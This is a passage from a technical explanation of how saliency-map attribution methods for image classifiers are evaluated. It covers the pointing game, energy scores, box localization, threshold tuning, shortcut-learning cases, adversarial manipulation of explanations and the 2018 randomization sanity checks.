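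*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) classifies the pointing game as a measure of plausibility because it compares saliency maps with human annotations. This classification doesn't settle whether a hit is also evidence about the model.

### How well does the middle of the image do?

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and make it large. Zhang and colleagues therefore included a centre baseline, which always points at the middle of the image and uses no network. It scored 69.5 percent on VOC07 and 27.7 percent on COCO, where the objects are smaller and more scattered. On the difficult images it fell to 42.6 percent on VOC07 and 19.4 percent on COCO.

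Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) repeated the comparison with more methods in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. The table shows some of their results in percent, with the score on all images first and the score on difficult images second.

| Method | VGG16, VOC07 | VGG16, COCO | ResNet50, VOC07 | ResNet50, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre baseline | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 |
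| DeconvNet | 67.5 / 44.2 | 30.7 / 23.0 | 68.6 / 44.7 | 30.0 / 21.9 |
| Gradient | 76.3 / 56.9 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 72.3 / 56.8 | 35.0 / 29.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 / 53.0 | 39.1 / 31.4 | 77.2 / 59.4 | 42.1 / 35.3 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 79.9 / 66.5 | 49.7 / 44.3 | 90.7 / 82.1 | 58.5 / 53.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 / 74.0 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 57.3 / 52.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 / 76.1 | 51.5 / 45.9 | 88.9 / 78.7 | 56.5 / 51.5 |

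Zhang and colleagues' Excitation Backprop sends the class score back through positive weights only, dividing it among the units in the layer below in proportion to each unit's weight times its activity. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class". Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations method searches for the region of a given size that keeps the class score highest when the rest of the image is blurred.

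On VOC07, DeconvNet scores lower with both networks than the centre baseline, which always points at the middle of the image. Its score of 67.5 percent would look respectable without that comparison. The maps do carry some information about position, since DeconvNet beats the baseline by about two points on the difficult images.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient score about the same on VOC07 with VGG16. With ResNet50, guided backpropagation scores 77.2 percent to the gradient's 72.3 on VOC07, and 42.1 to 35.0 on COCO. The method with the cleaner pictures therefore found objects at least as well as the gradient, and often better, even though its maps barely change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Its score falls more than the gradient's on difficult images, as one would expect of maps that change little with the class. With VGG16 on VOC07, guided backpropagation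 drops by 22.9 points, the gradient by 19.4 and Grad-CAM by 12.6.

When an image set has many large central objects, the methods' scores also fall closer together. On VOC07 with VGG16, guided backpropagation scores 75.9 percent and Grad-CAM 86.6, but Grad-CAM's gain over the centre baseline is nearly three times as large, at 17.0 points compared with 6.3.

The same method can score differently in two versions of the pointing game. For VGG16 on VOC07, DeconvNet scores 67.5 percent here but 75.5 percent in the 2016 paper, although the networks were the same ones, converted to different software. The scores probably differ because Zhang and colleagues used an "improved version" of DeconvNet. Its scores of 75.5 percent on all images and 52.8 percent on difficult ones are very close to those Fong and colleagues report for guided backpropagation, so the improved version may have been guided backpropagation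 or something much like it.

Some maps also need preparation before the pointing game can score them. Zhang and colleagues blurred the gradient and DeconvNet maps slightly, which raised their scores a little. The extremal perturbations method produces masks of ones and zeros with no single highest pixel, so Fong and colleagues added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum. They used smaller masks for COCO because its objects are smaller, which is sensible but gives the method a hint about the target's size.

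### Counting the whole map

The pointing game ignores every pixel but one. The energy pointing game, which *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced along with a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM, measures how much of the map's total score falls inside the box. If $M_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, with no negative values, and $B$ is the set of pixels inside the box, then

$$\text{Energy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} M_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

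The two games can give opposite results for the same map. For example, an image might be 10 by 10 pixels, with a box 3 pixels high and 6 wide. In its saliency map, one pixel inside the box has a score of 10 and 45 pixels outside it score 2 each, while the rest score 0. Without a tolerance margin, the pointing game records a hit because the highest pixel is inside the box. But the box contains only 10 of the map's total score of 100, so the energy is 0.10. A uniform grey map would have a higher energy, 0.18, because the box covers 18 percent of the image.

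In Map B, by contrast, each of the 18 pixels in the box scores 5, and a single pixel in a far corner scores 10. The pointing game counts this as a miss because the highest-scoring pixel is outside the box, but the energy is 0.90 because the box contains 90 of the map's 100 points.

Map A would therefore pass a test that checks only its peak, even though most of its score falls on the background. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) cites an earlier finding that the pointing game is too easy to pass in this way, and uses a version that counts every pixel above a threshold as a hit or a miss.

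The baseline for the energy score is the fraction of the image that the box covers, which is what a uniform map would score. Very large boxes would therefore give any method a high score. *Score-CAM* excludes images where the object fills more than half of the picture and uses only images with a single box for the class. It also notes that outlines would be more accurate than boxes.

Related methods can score so similarly that their ranking is of little help in choosing between them. *IS-CAM* (2020) compares six members of the CAM family on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. With the network ResNet-18, all six put between 43.30 and 43.56 percent of their energy inside the box. The new method, IS-CAM, came first with VGG-16, by a tenth of a point, but fourth with ResNet-18.

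### From a map to a box

The ImageNet localization test asks for the whole extent of the object. Selvaraju and colleagues scored Grad-CAM on it as follows. They let the network predict a class and computed the map for that class. They kept the pixels with at least 15 percent of the map's maximum value, which usually form several connected patches, and drew the smallest box around the largest patch. The test then compares this box $P$ with the human box $B$ by intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

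$$\mathrm{IoU}(P, B) = \frac{|P \cap B|}{|P \cup B|}$$

The usual pass mark for intersection over union is 0.5. Two boxes of equal size score exactly 0.5 if one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width. A box that fits a dog's head exactly fails if it covers only a quarter of the box around the whole dog.

In map B from the example above, all 18 pixels in the box survive a threshold of 15 percent of the maximum and form the largest patch, so the predicted box matches the human one exactly. The stray pixel that made map B miss in the pointing game doesn't affect the predicted box.

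For the ImageNet challenge, the predicted label must also be right. The top-1 error counts only the network's first guess, and the top-5 error accepts a correct label and box among its first five. Selvaraju and colleagues reported these errors, in percent:

| Method and network | Top-1 localization | Top-5 localization | Top-1 classification | Top-5 classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, VGG-16 | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 | 10.89 |
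| Contrastive Excitation Backprop, VGG-16 | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 | 10.89 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 | 10.89 |
| CAM, modified VGG-16 | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 | 12.20 |

Grad-CAM has the lowest top-1 error, but it leads CAM because its classifier is more accurate. That classifier, VGG-16, labels 69.62 percent of the images correctly. Grad-CAM gets both the label and the box right for 43.49 percent of all images, or 62 percent of the correctly labelled ones. CAM's boxes are slightly better, but it needs a modified network that labels only 66.60 percent of the images correctly. It gets both right for 42.80 percent of all images, or 64 percent of the correctly labelled ones. The gradient method's figure also depends partly on GrabCut, a program that separates objects from their background by colour, which turned the gradients into regions before the boxes were drawn.

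Contrastive Excitation Backprop is among the best methods in the pointing game but the worst in this table. Zhang and colleagues saw the same reversal in their box test on ImageNet, where they supplied the true label. The contrastive version had an error of 57.0 percent, while the ordinary version had the lowest error of all the methods, 38.7 percent. They attribute this to the contrastive map usually highlighting only the most distinctive part of an object, which helps in locating a single point but hurts in finding the object's full extent.

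A change can also improve a map's score on the box test while making the map worse at telling classes apart. When Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM's gradients with the backward rule of guided backpropagation, the maps became less specific to their class, yet the top-1 localization error fell from 59.65 to 59.14 percent. (These errors are higher than in the table because they come from a single crop of each image instead of ten.) Using DeconvNet's rule raised the error to 83.95 percent, and leaving out Grad-CAM's final ReLU raised it to 74.98 percent.

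### Progress that came from tuning

Drawing a box from a saliency map requires a threshold, and researchers can choose it by looking at the human-drawn boxes. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) showed how much this had distorted research on weakly supervised localization, which tries to find objects with a model trained only on image labels because boxes are expensive to draw. CAM was the standard starting point, and later methods tried to make its maps cover more of the object, for example by hiding parts of the image during training. Between CAM and 2019, reported top-1 localization accuracy rose steadily, from 43.6 to 48.7 percent on ImageNet and from 49.4 to 62.3 percent on CUB, a collection of bird photographs.

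Choe and colleagues found that researchers had used human-drawn boxes after all, to choose their methods' settings. Some had tried out different settings on the test images. One paper had picked its threshold by "observing a few qualitative results", which is also a form of human supervision.

Others kept the threshold fixed, usually at 0.2 of the maximum, but this can make one method seem much better than another that separates the object from the background equally well. Suppose that one method's map gives a duck's face the value 1, its body 0.15 and the background 0.05. A threshold of 0.2 keeps only the face, so the box is far too small. If another method gives the face 1, the body 0.4 and the background 0.1, the same threshold yields a perfect box around the whole duck. A threshold of 0.1 would have given the first method a perfect box too.

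To remove this effect, Choe and colleagues gave every method its own best threshold. With $N$ images, and $\mathrm{box}(M,\tau)$ for the box that map $M$ yields at threshold $\tau$, their score is

$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAcc} = \max_\tau \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{box}(M^{(n)}, \tau),\, B^{(n)}\big) \ge 0.5\Big]$$

The sum counts the images whose box passes. They supplied the true label, so that classification errors no longer mattered, and they allowed every method the same small set of annotated images, separate from the test images, for choosing its other settings. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method, network and image set, which took about 9,000 hours of GPU time. For OpenImages, a third collection, they had masks and scored the maps by pixel precision and recall, so its numbers are on a different scale. The averages over three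 networks were:

| | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre baseline | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best of five later methods | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Model trained on the few annotated images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

Nearly all of the apparent progress over CAM disappeared, with the best later method beating it by 0.2 points on average across the three collections. A simple model trained directly on the few annotated images did better than any of these methods, so the annotations would have been more useful for training than for choosing settings.

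The centre baseline here is a blob in the middle of the image, which becomes a central box at its best threshold. It passes the test on more than half of the ImageNet photographs. With random settings, the methods did worse than this baseline in 66 percent of the trials on the bird photographs. In the older box test of Zhang and colleagues, CAM had an accuracy of 51.9 percent, no better than the central box, though the two set-ups differ in detail.

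Choe and colleagues also argue that image labels alone are not enough to determine where an object ends. Most duck photographs show water, but few show the duck's feet. If water is better evidence for "duck" than feet are, a map that correctly scores each patch by the strength of its evidence will rank the water above the feet. No threshold can then keep the feet and drop the water. Choe and colleagues prove that thresholding such a map can recover the exact object only if every part of the object is at least as strong evidence for the class as any part of the background. Better tuning cannot solve this problem, but photographs of water without ducks could help.

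They did not test gradient maps or guided backpropagation, which researchers seldom included in these benchmarks. The lesson about thresholds applies to those methods too, since Zhang and colleagues had used held-out images to choose a separate threshold for each method in their box test. The pointing game avoids the problem because it needs no threshold.

### Boxes, masks and newer networks

The centre of a correct box can fall outside the object. *PinGround* (2026), a paper on models that locate objects from a text query, reports that among predicted boxes that matched a human box on COCO, 14.1 percent had a centre outside the object's mask, often because the object, such as a chair or dining table, filled little of its box.

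In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues measured how boxes affect the scores. Their benchmark covers 13 attribution methods and 8 networks: the convolutional ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across the patches. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with masks. They replaced each mask with the tightest box around it for the pointing game, but kept the mask for the energy score.

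The boxes covered 59 percent of the image on average, and the masks covered 18 percent. A randomly chosen point landed inside the box 61 percent of the time, so 0.61 is roughly the chance level for the pointing game. The chance level for the energy score is 0.18. The table shows three of the methods. VarGrad is a variant of SmoothGrad that takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean.

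| Network | Grad-CAM: peak in box | Grad-CAM: energy in mask | VarGrad: peak in box | VarGrad: energy in mask | Gradient: peak in box | Gradient: energy in mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
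| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that can run on it scored at least 0.92 in the pointing game. The targets are so large and central that almost any compact map near the middle gets a hit, so the game can't separate good methods from mediocre ones. Grad-CAM got three perfect scores in the pointing game, but its corresponding scores on the energy measure are between 0.51 and 0.60, which means its maps put little more than half of their score on the object. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM by energy on five of the eight networks. On MaxViT-S, the plain gradient is slightly below chance in the pointing game but clearly above chance by energy.

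Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's inflated scores to the boxes, which are probably part of the cause. But they changed two things at once, replacing the boxes with masks and scoring the whole map instead of its single highest pixel. In *IS-CAM*, which used other networks and images, Grad-CAM put only 42 to 44 percent of its energy inside ordinary boxes, so counting the whole map may account for much of the drop. Coarse maps also score worse against a precise outline. On several of these networks, the Grad-CAM map has 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, and a cell on the edge of an object also covers some background.

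Comparing networks avoids this difficulty because the test stays the same. Grad-CAM's pointing score falls from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is below chance, and its energy score also falls. Over all pairs of networks, the average rank correlation between the methods' pointing scores was 0.35, so a method's rank on one network only weakly predicts its rank on another. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet were not among the 13 methods, so the older results for them remain untested on these newer networks.

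Results can also depend on whether a threshold is applied to the map. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, scored maps against masks, outlines, boxes and single points made from the same objects, using several measures, including intersection over union and both pointing games. They ranked the combinations once with the full range of values in the map and once after a threshold had reduced the map to ones and zeros. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.67 for simple drawn shapes and −0.17 for chest scans, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. On the chest scans, the type of annotation that best matched a method's maps changed between the two rankings for three of the four methods.

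## Does agreement with a human bounding box show what the model used?

A bounding box records where a person saw the object, while a saliency map is supposed to record which pixels the classifier relied on. Judging the map by the box therefore takes an argument, which papers seldom spell out:

- The classifier is accurate, so it relies on the object.
- If a classifier relies on the object, a faithful map of it will highlight the object.
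- This map highlights the object, so it is faithful.

Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) argue in *Believe The HiPe* that the weak point of the pointing game is its assumption that an accurate classifier is accurate because it learned the same features a person would use. Their counterexample is a classifier that treats a microwave as evidence for a fridge, because the two often appear together in kitchens. A faithful map would highlight the microwave too, and the pointing game would penalise it for doing so.

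The argument's last step fails even for a classifier that does rely on the object. Every faithful map may fall on the object, but that doesn't mean every map on the object is faithful. Similarly, a broken thermometer stuck at 37°C reads about the same on a healthy person as a working one.

### Two classifiers and two maps

Suppose one classifier recognises cows by the cow and another by the grass, and we have two methods of making saliency maps. The first is perfectly faithful to what the classifier used. The second is an object finder, a program that highlights the cow in the photograph without using the classifier.

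| | Faithful map | Map from the object finder |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that uses the cow | On the cow: a hit, and correct | On the cow: a hit, and correct |
| Classifier that uses the grass | On the grass: a miss, but correct | On the cow: a hit, but wrong |

If a classifier uses the cow in 80 of 100 photographs and the grass in the other 20, the faithful method scores 80 percent. The object finder scores 100 percent because it always marks the cow, although its maps are wrong for the 20 photographs where the classifier used the grass. The faithful method can tie with the object finder if the classifier uses the cow every time, but it can never beat it. Sarpong and Commey describe the same failure, in which a map overlaps perfectly with the annotation but is unfaithful because the model relied on something outside the box.

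A box can also include parts of the object that the model didn't use. If a network recognises a bird by its beak alone, a map that highlights the wing is wrong, but it still counts as a hit because the box covers the whole bird.

Misses are hard to interpret too. On one of the newer networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested, Grad-CAM's pointing score was below chance. Grad-CAM may describe that network badly, or the network may rely more on the object's surroundings, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) note in *Ablation Path Saliency* that one could even regard misses as the most insightful cases, since they suggest that the classifier is using information from an unexpected part of the image.

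### Accurate classifiers that used something else

Researchers use the name Clever Hans for a model that succeeds through an unintended cue, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse was reading the faces of its questioners and could not answer when it couldn't see them.

The best-known case in image recognition also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, which researchers also use for the pointing game. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were very accurate on horses. The researchers made saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation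 (LRP), which passes the output score back through the model and divides it among the pixels. For the neural network, the maps highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, they highlighted the lower left corner of some photographs, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one of these tags, and nobody had noticed that the tags were distinctive of horses.

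Besides examining the maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited photographs and showed directly that the Fisher vector classifier depended on the tag. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, this classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened significantly, while the neural network's decision hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

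On the tagged photographs, a pointing game would have counted saliency maps that highlighted the tag as misses whenever the tag lay outside the horse's bounding box. Anyone choosing a method by its score would have had a reason to reject the maps that exposed the model's reliance on the tag.

The neural network had also learned a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the borders. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through the maps for all 20 classes. They found it only with an automated method that groups similar maps, and then confirmed that changing the kind of padding strongly affected the network's output. So the same network could rely on the object for one class and on the border for another.

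These examples, like the cow on the beach and the huskies in the snow, show that a classifier can be highly accurate without relying on the object. But they are individual cases, so they don't establish how often accurate classifiers do this.

### Moving the map while the answers stay the same

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, deliberately changed the saliency maps of three ImageNet networks while keeping their classifications right. They continued training the networks on the ordinary objective, which preserved the classifications, and added a penalty for saliency maps that differed from a target chosen in advance.

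One target for the manipulated Grad-CAM maps was the frame around the edge of the image. The table shows the results for this target, with success measured on 10,000 validation images.

| Network | Maps successfully moved | Top-1 accuracy before | Top-1 accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| ResNet50 | 97.3% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 74.4% | 73.7% |

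When they manipulated these networks' Grad-CAM or LRP maps, top-1 accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points. SmoothGrad maps were harder to manipulate, and doing so convincingly on VGG19 lowered top-5 accuracy by around 10 percent. They also made composite images of elephants and fire engines and trained networks to swap the maps for the two classes. One such manipulation swapped VGG19's Grad-CAM maps in 96.5 percent of the test images, but the swap almost always failed on DenseNet121.

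A network's accuracy might barely change even if it reaches its answers differently, in which case the moved maps could still be faithful. Heo and colleagues tested this on one manipulated DenseNet121 by altering pixels in order of importance and measuring how much the predictions worsened. Following the order given by the original network's map affected both networks almost equally, which suggests that both relied on similar regions. Following the order given by the manipulated map worsened predictions less than following a random order. For this network at least, the manipulation apparently moved the map without changing the basis of the decision.

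A pointing game would give low scores to maps that highlight the frame, so it would detect this manipulation. A manipulation that produces high scores is a greater worry. Heo and colleagues imagine a developer who hides a model's reliance on race from a regulator, and they altered an income classifier so that its maps no longer showed race and sex as important. Someone could presumably alter a classifier that relies on the background in the same way, so that its maps highlight the object and score well.

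Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, move the gradient map without changing the classifier's probabilities at all, by the trick described earlier of adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. To see what this could do to a localization score, let $x_m$ be the middle pixel of the image and choose $g(x) = K x_m$. Then

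$$\left|\frac{\partial (S_c + g)}{\partial x_m}\right| = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_m} + K\right|,$$

and the gradient at every other pixel stays the same. If $K$ is large enough, the middle pixel is the highest in every gradient map, for every image and every class. The method's pointing score on VOC07 would then be that of the centre baseline, about 70 percent. Using a corner pixel instead would make the score collapse. Two classifiers that give identical probabilities for every image could therefore get completely different scores.

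One remedy for this trick is to take the gradient of the difference between two logits, where $g$ cancels. The trick doesn't affect the gradient of the loss either, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that one can manipulate that gradient by adding a small, high-frequency wave $\epsilon \sin(m x)$ to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while its derivative can change by as much as 10.

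Someone has to add such functions to a network deliberately, so these constructions don't show that ordinary maps are wrong. But Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that in ordinary networks, a logit partly measures how typical an image is of its class. If so, the gradient for a picture of a cow would highlight whatever makes it look like a typical cow, which may not be what the classifier uses to tell cows from horses. Gradient maps could then fall on the object for reasons that have little to do with the decision.

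They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network to strengthen this property and another to weaken it, then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy remained. Gradients from the strengthened network did well, and those from the weakened network did worst. Surprisingly, the strengthened network's gradients also identified the unimportant pixels of an ordinary network better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This supports their view that good-looking gradients depend on something besides the classifier's decision rule, though they describe it as a possible cause rather than an established one.

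### What the score is good for

Cooper and colleagues use the pointing game despite their criticism, calling it "a reasonable proxy, given a well trained model". Sagemüller and Verdier argue that high scores from several existing methods are some indication that the classifier largely bases its decisions on features of the real objects, so a useful new method should score similarly.

How strongly a localization score supports a map depends on what else could have produced the score. Suppose a faithful map hits the object 80 percent of the time, because the classifier usually relies on the object, and a map of random noise hits it 20 percent of the time. Each hit is four times as likely from the faithful map as from noise, so after a few dozen images there is very little doubt that the map is better than noise. But the object finder hits every time, so a hit is slightly more likely from the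 object finder than from the faithful map. Localization scores can therefore rule out maps that carry no information about where the object is, but they can't rule out the methods that would mislead people most, which find objects by some route other than the classifier's reasoning.

A fairer use of the pointing game is to compare settings of a single method on a single classifier. Sagemüller and Verdier did this with their own method, which gradually replaces the image with a blurred version, in an order that preserves the classification for as long as possible. The method needs some smoothing to avoid meaningless patterns, and the pointing game helped them judge how much. It also revealed a fault in one version, which scored 52.4 percent on 100 VOC07 images, compared with 71.4 percent for the centre baseline on the same images. They found that strong smoothing tended to push the map's highest-valued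 pixel to the edge of the picture. Once they suppressed the edges of the maps, the score rose to 76.4 percent.

Part of that improvement may be an artefact of the test. Suppressing the edges moves the peaks towards the middle of the image, where photographers tend to put large objects. On the difficult images, where the middle is a poor guess for the object's location, the score rose by only 8.9 points, from 40.0 to 48.9, compared with 24 points on all images. Sagemüller and Verdier caution that the best-scoring settings are a reasonable starting point, not necessarily the best for attribution.

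### Controlling what the model can use

Localization is much better evidence of what a classifier used when the experimenter knows which region it must have used. One simple way to know this is to use images that contain little besides the object. Cooper and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits partly because the images had no scenery for the network to exploit, so a well-trained network should be using the digit itself. Other experiments design the task so that the classifier has to use a known region.

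The grid pointing game joins photographs of different classes into one image, for example in a two-by-two grid. The tester computes the map for one class and measures what share of its positive score falls in the cell with that class's photograph. A uniform map would get 25 percent on a two-by-two grid. Scoring by cell removes the penalty for using context within the original photograph. If the classifier uses grass to recognise a cow, the grass is in the cow's cell and counts as correct. However, the classifier still takes the whole grid as input, so grass in a neighbouring photograph of a horse could also raise the score for "cow", and a faithful map would lose points for showing this.

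Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, closed this gap by cutting connections in the network. In their DiFull setting, the network processes each cell separately, and the logit for a class depends only on that class's own cell. Any score a map gives to another cell is then certainly wrong. In DiPart, only the final classification step is restricted to the cell. The earlier layers still run over the whole grid, so pixels just across a border can slightly influence the logit.

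Gradient-based methods that work back to the pixels did poorly in the ordinary grid game but were nearly perfect in DiFull, because no signal flows back into a cell that has no connection to the logit. Grad-CAM did worse in DiFull than in the ordinary game. It gives each feature map one averaged weight for the whole image, so when two cells contained the same class, it highlighted both, although only one could have affected the logit. Layer-CAM, a related method that doesn't average the gradients, avoided this error.

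DiFull can prove that a map is wrong, but a perfect score is only weak evidence that the map is right. The test checks whether a map stays within the right cell, not whether it highlights the right pixels there. Guided backpropagation passes for the same reason as the plain gradient, even though its maps barely depend on the learned weights.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces BAM, a benchmark close to the two-by-two example above. Its images are objects pasted into scenes, with every kind of object appearing in every kind of scene. Yang and Kim trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images. Because the two labels are independent, knowing one doesn't help a classifier predict the other. A faithful method should therefore give the object's pixels more importance for the object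 classifier than for the scene classifier. Yang and Kim score this difference, so an object finder, which gives the same map for both classifiers, gets zero.

They also pasted one object into scenes of every class, which made it useless for telling the scenes apart, and checked whether a map gave that region more importance than it had before the object was added. Some methods were more likely than others to make this mistake. Such a map would score well on an ordinary localization test, because the region it highlights does contain an object.

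In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) controlled which part of each image predicted its label. They reassigned the labels of real photographs so that the original content no longer predicted them, then altered part of each image, for instance with a watermark or a blur, in a way that depended on the new label. If the new labels are random, a network that ignores the alterations can do no better than chance on photographs it has not seen. High accuracy on those photographs therefore proves that the network uses the altered region, whereas accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show which region a network uses. Zhou and colleagues found serious deficiencies in the saliency maps they tested, which often gave much of their score to pixels outside the altered region.

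*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests explanations on individual object parts, using computer-generated birds whose classes differ in parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The researchers can remove one part, render the scene again and measure how much the class score falls. This drop estimates the part's importance to that particular network, and they compare it with the importance the explanation assigns to the part. Unlike a comparison with a bounding box, this test can penalise a map that highlights the wing when the network relied on the beak. Because the scene is rendered again, natural-looking scenery fills the space where the part was, instead of a grey square. The study covered 24 combinations of network and explanation method and found different strengths and weaknesses among them.

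Sarpong and Commey describe a similar approach for text, which is to plant a telltale word in the training examples, verify that the trained model uses it, and only then check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. The verification matters because a model may not use a cue that is available to it. They add that the constructed task has to match the fault one hopes to find. A method that finds watermarks reliably may still miss a subtle dependence on texture, and a network trained on cartoon birds may work differently from one trained on photographs.

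### Fidelity or plausibility?

Surveys of the field still disagree about what localization measures. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, define fidelity as the extent to which an explanation faithfully reflects the model's behaviour. They then list the pointing game and intersection over union as measures of fidelity, on the grounds that they compare the map with ground-truth masks. Sarpong and Commey (2026) object that localization metrics conflate plausibility with faithfulness. Their reporting checklist asks for at least one randomization check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and none of the measures it suggests uses human annotations. (They do list intersection over union among the standard evaluations for image classifiers.)

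For ordinary photographs, Sarpong and Commey are right. Scoring an existing map against a box requires no further information about the classifier, and an object finder can get a perfect score without any classifier. Wan and colleagues' classification would be correct for a test in which the marked region is known to have determined the output. Their table also lists two of the BAM measures under fidelity, with the same mark as the pointing game, so a reader choosing a measure from it could test agreement with human annotators while believing they had tested faithfulness to the model.

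## What did the 2018 sanity checks test and find?

A program that finds objects without using the classifier can get a perfect localization score. An easy way to detect such a program is to change the classifier, because its maps will stay the same. Adebayo and colleagues based their 2018 tests on this idea. They compared each method's maps for a trained network with its maps for a network that had learned nothing, or nothing useful, and looked for methods whose maps did not change.

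### When insensitivity disqualifies a method

Every saliency method has invariances, which are changes to the model or data that don't alter its maps. Some are harmless. For example, adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the predictions nor the gradient map. An invariance counts against a method only if it conflicts with the map's purpose. Someone debugging a network wants to know what it learned, which is stored in its weights. If replacing the weights with random numbers doesn't change the map, the map contains no information about what the network learned, however good it looks.

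The same reasoning applies to the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a method gives the same maps whether a model was trained on the random diagnoses or the real ones, the maps can't explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

A map that doesn't depend on the weights can't be informative about them, but a map that does depend on them may still be wrong. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and painted the resulting noise would pass the checks. In slides for a later talk on the work, Adebayo and colleagues say that the checks show whether a method is invariant, not whether it is good.

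### Two ways to ruin a network

The model parameter randomization test replaces learned weights with random ones and keeps the architecture. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layer, which produces the logits, and then each lower layer in turn, leaving the layers above it random. They computed a saliency map after each step. After the first step, the lower layers still respond to beaks and feathers, but the random top layer turns those responses into arbitrary class scores. The later steps destroy the feature detectors too.

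In the other version, they reset one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others to find out which layers a map depends on.

Their largest network was Inception v3, a convolutional classifier for ImageNet photographs whose five best guesses include the right label 93.9 percent of the time. They reset its weights to random values in 17 stages. They also tested small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes. A network with two convolutional layers classified 99.2 percent of the digits correctly, and one with only fully connected layers classified 98.7 percent. The random weights came from a normal distribution without its extreme values. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

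In the data randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. No rule connects the pictures with these labels, so the network has to memorise them, and it does no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test pictures for both. They ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

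Failing the data randomization test is weaker evidence against a method than failing the parameter randomization test. A network that has memorised its training pictures may still have learned to detect strokes and curves, because these help tell pictures apart. A peer reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues raised this possibility, but agreed that one would hope to see the maps change.

### Measuring how much a map has changed

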